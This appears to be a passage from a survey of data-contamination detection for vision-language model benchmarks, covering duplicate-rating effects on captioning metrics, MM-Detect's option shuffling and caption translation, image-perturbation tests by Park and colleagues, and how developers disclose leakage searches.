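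Duplicates had little effect on DENEB, whose specific gain of 0.3 points could be chance. Spica's training set repeats each duplicated pair 6.4 times on average, once per rating, whereas Nebula's stores it once with the mean rating. To test whether this difference matters, Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on both sets. It gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's. A simple linear formula gained only about two points from either, so the effect also depends on how much a model can memorise.

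Excluding the duplicates from training changes the ranking on the Polaris test set. Pearl would rank first if trained on them but comes twelfth without them, although the general loss of about one point may make that place slightly too low. Three general vision-language models, which were not trained on the ratings and were only prompted to score each caption, now share first place. A linear formula fitted to the features of an existing network comes fourth, ahead of Pearl, DENEB and an older metric, Polos.

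Zhang and colleagues do not dispute the scores that each team published for its own metric, because the teams used test sets that hardly overlapped their training data. The problem arises when a later paper tests an older metric on a newer dataset. Three papers compare new metrics with Polos on the Nebula test set, a quarter of which is in Polos's training set. Retraining suggests that this overlap gives Polos an advantage of about 1.7 points.

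### MM-Detect: shuffled options and translated captions

Outsiders cannot search an undisclosed training set for test images, and incomplete records make disclosed sets hard to check too. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared patient identifiers across collections of scanned tissue. The highest published accuracies came from models whose training sets overlapped with more than 90% of the test cases. The audit found no overlap for several other models, but it treats that result only as a lower bound on the true overlap because their training data were either undisclosed or lacked identifiers.

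Some researchers therefore look for signs of leakage in a model's answers. Song and colleagues developed MM-Detect, which alters the text of a benchmark and checks whether accuracy drops. It has two versions:

- For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct one moves. A model that has memorised "B" will now be wrong.
- For captions, it hides a word and asks the model to fill it in. It then translates the caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording, and hides a word again. A model that has memorised the original caption should do worse on the new one.

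To test the method, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with benchmark items added to the training data. When 1,340 ScienceQA test questions were added, shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points but hardly changed the clean model's accuracy. When 1,000 NoCaps captions were added, translation lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the clean model.

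The drop in accuracy after shuffling is a poor measure of inflation. Adding the ScienceQA questions raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, and 5.9 points of that gain remained after the answer options were shuffled. The model had evidently memorised many answers by their content rather than by their position.

MM-Detect's threshold for "minor" leakage, a drop of 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions, is too low. When Song and colleagues shuffled the ScienceQA test options for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, 10.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong. Its accuracy rose by 1.3 points, so 11.8% must have changed from wrong to right. With that many changed answers among 1,340 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.3 points, so a drop of 0.2 points is well within chance variation.

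Larger drops can also be false alarms. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a set of captioned artworks, because it was too new to have leaked much. Yet accuracy on Vintage fell by 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Song and colleagues' thresholds class both drops as "severe". Translation may have made these captions harder to complete. MM-Detect also picks the hidden word at random each time, so a model may have to guess "bike" in one version of a caption and "woods" in the other.

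When the answer options were reordered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 points on its test questions. The larger drop is well beyond chance, but developers may legitimately use the training questions. On MMStar, another recent benchmark, the model switched from right to wrong on 15.9% of the questions, though its overall score did not fall. Much of its sensitivity to option order therefore seems unrelated to ScienceQA.

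The test can also miss known exposure. InternVL2's developers list ScienceQA among its training data, but shuffling the options lowered its accuracy on the training questions by only 0.3 points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss exposure if a model generalises well or if its developers shuffled the options during training.

They also tested for leaked text by giving MMStar's questions, without the pictures, to the language models underlying several vision-language models. LLaMA 2 answered 25.6% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 23.8%, so it was right on 34% of those it attempted, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Memorised questions could explain the difference, but so could wrong options that can be ruled out without the picture.

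### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, alter the picture instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of the picture, changed to fit that answer.
3. An image generator draws the new picture from the description and an outline of the original, which preserves the layout.
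4. People discard every new picture for which the question has no clear answer.

In one example, a road sign changes from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign should answer correctly both times, but one that has memorised the original will still say 35. Park and colleagues count a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the new pictures than on the originals.

They fine-tuned two open models on the benchmarks themselves for one to three passes. The table gives accuracy before and after three passes, for one way of fine-tuning each model:

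| Model and benchmark | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar, contaminated | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL on RealWorldQA, clean | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL on RealWorldQA, contaminated | 85.2% | 46.6% | −38.6 |

The test flagged every contaminated model, including those trained on reworded questions or on a mixture of six benchmarks. It also worked with pairs of real photographs from NaturalBench, where accuracy fell by up to 46 points, so artefacts of the image generator cannot explain the result. MM-Detect's option shuffling met none of Park and colleagues' three criteria for a detector: it should need no clean model for comparison, work across training methods and give a stronger signal with more exposure.

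Most of these models had trained on little besides benchmarks, which is far heavier exposure than a leak among millions of images. In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training samples and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them once. Its accuracy was 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the altered ones. Under the test, this drop counts as contamination, but the difference is eight questions out of 440 and could easily be chance. The clean model scored 52.1% on the original pictures, slightly more than the model trained on them, so a positive result does not show that leakage inflated a score.

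Using zero as the cut-off can produce both false positives and false negatives. The clean Qwen2-VL model passed by only four questions on RealWorldQA. A model that answers nearly all the original questions correctly has little room to improve on the altered ones, so a few badly drawn pictures could make it look contaminated. On MMStar, the altered pictures were so much easier for LLaVA-1.5 that leakage could raise its score on the original pictures by 20 points without triggering the test.

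The method also needs questions that depend on the picture and pictures that the generator can redraw. After people discarded the failures, 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and about a third of MMStar's 1,500 remained.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored three to four points higher on the altered pictures of RealWorldQA than on the originals. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' assumption that both models were clean, but because that was only an assumption, the result can't show how reliable the test is for closed models. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026.

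### Calibrating tests on models with a known history

Other tests use the order of a benchmark's items. A model that has memorised the published file should assign a higher probability to the items in their original order than in a shuffled one. Xu and colleagues found such a signal in a medical model on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. But BLIP-2, which has no known medical training, gave the same signal, so Xu and colleagues attributed it to how the file is arranged. If neighbouring questions concern the same image, for example, any model may assign a higher probability to the published order.

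Including a model that is unlikely to have trained on the benchmark exposed this false alarm. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), which describes a Russian benchmark, instead uses a model known to have trained on the test items. It fine-tunes a copy of a base model on part of the benchmark, then uses the original and the copy to develop a test that estimates the probability that a model trained on a given item. A copy deliberately trained on the benchmark may still behave differently from a model that trained on an item once, among millions of others.

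### What developers disclose

Some developers describe their searches in detail. *Flamingo* (2022), which presents an early vision-language model, reports that its developers searched two collections of captioned pictures for images from six benchmarks, which it names. They did not remove benchmark images from a collection of web pages with 185 million images, but a check found 1,314 possible copies there, 125 of them exact. They did not search their 27 million training videos either, because none came from YouTube or Flickr, the sources of their video benchmarks. This gives weaker assurance than a search would, since people repost videos on other sites.

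Reports from 2026 use different rules for removing leaked images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* removes training samples only if both image and text match. *ViCLIP-OT* removes test images if the image alone matches, and leaves its training set intact because Vietnamese data is scarce. It reports its detector, its threshold and counts for each dataset. The search flagged most of KTVIC's test images and 65.4% of its training images. Two models described by their developers as free of leakage may therefore have met very different standards.

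Park and colleagues observe that the developers of many recent models do not describe removing test items. Technical reports often name the datasets used, so Song and colleagues could infer possible overlap, but they could not count shared images. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that even the open models that did best in the captioning audit had trained on COCO or Flickr pictures with their reference captions, because nobody has documented the training data image by image. They left out closed models partly because outsiders cannot audit them.

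*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing AI models, recommends recording what leaked, what access the auditors had, and the detector's calibration data and false-alarm rate. It also recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff comes before the release, newly written questions cannot have leaked, but the pictures may have been online for years.
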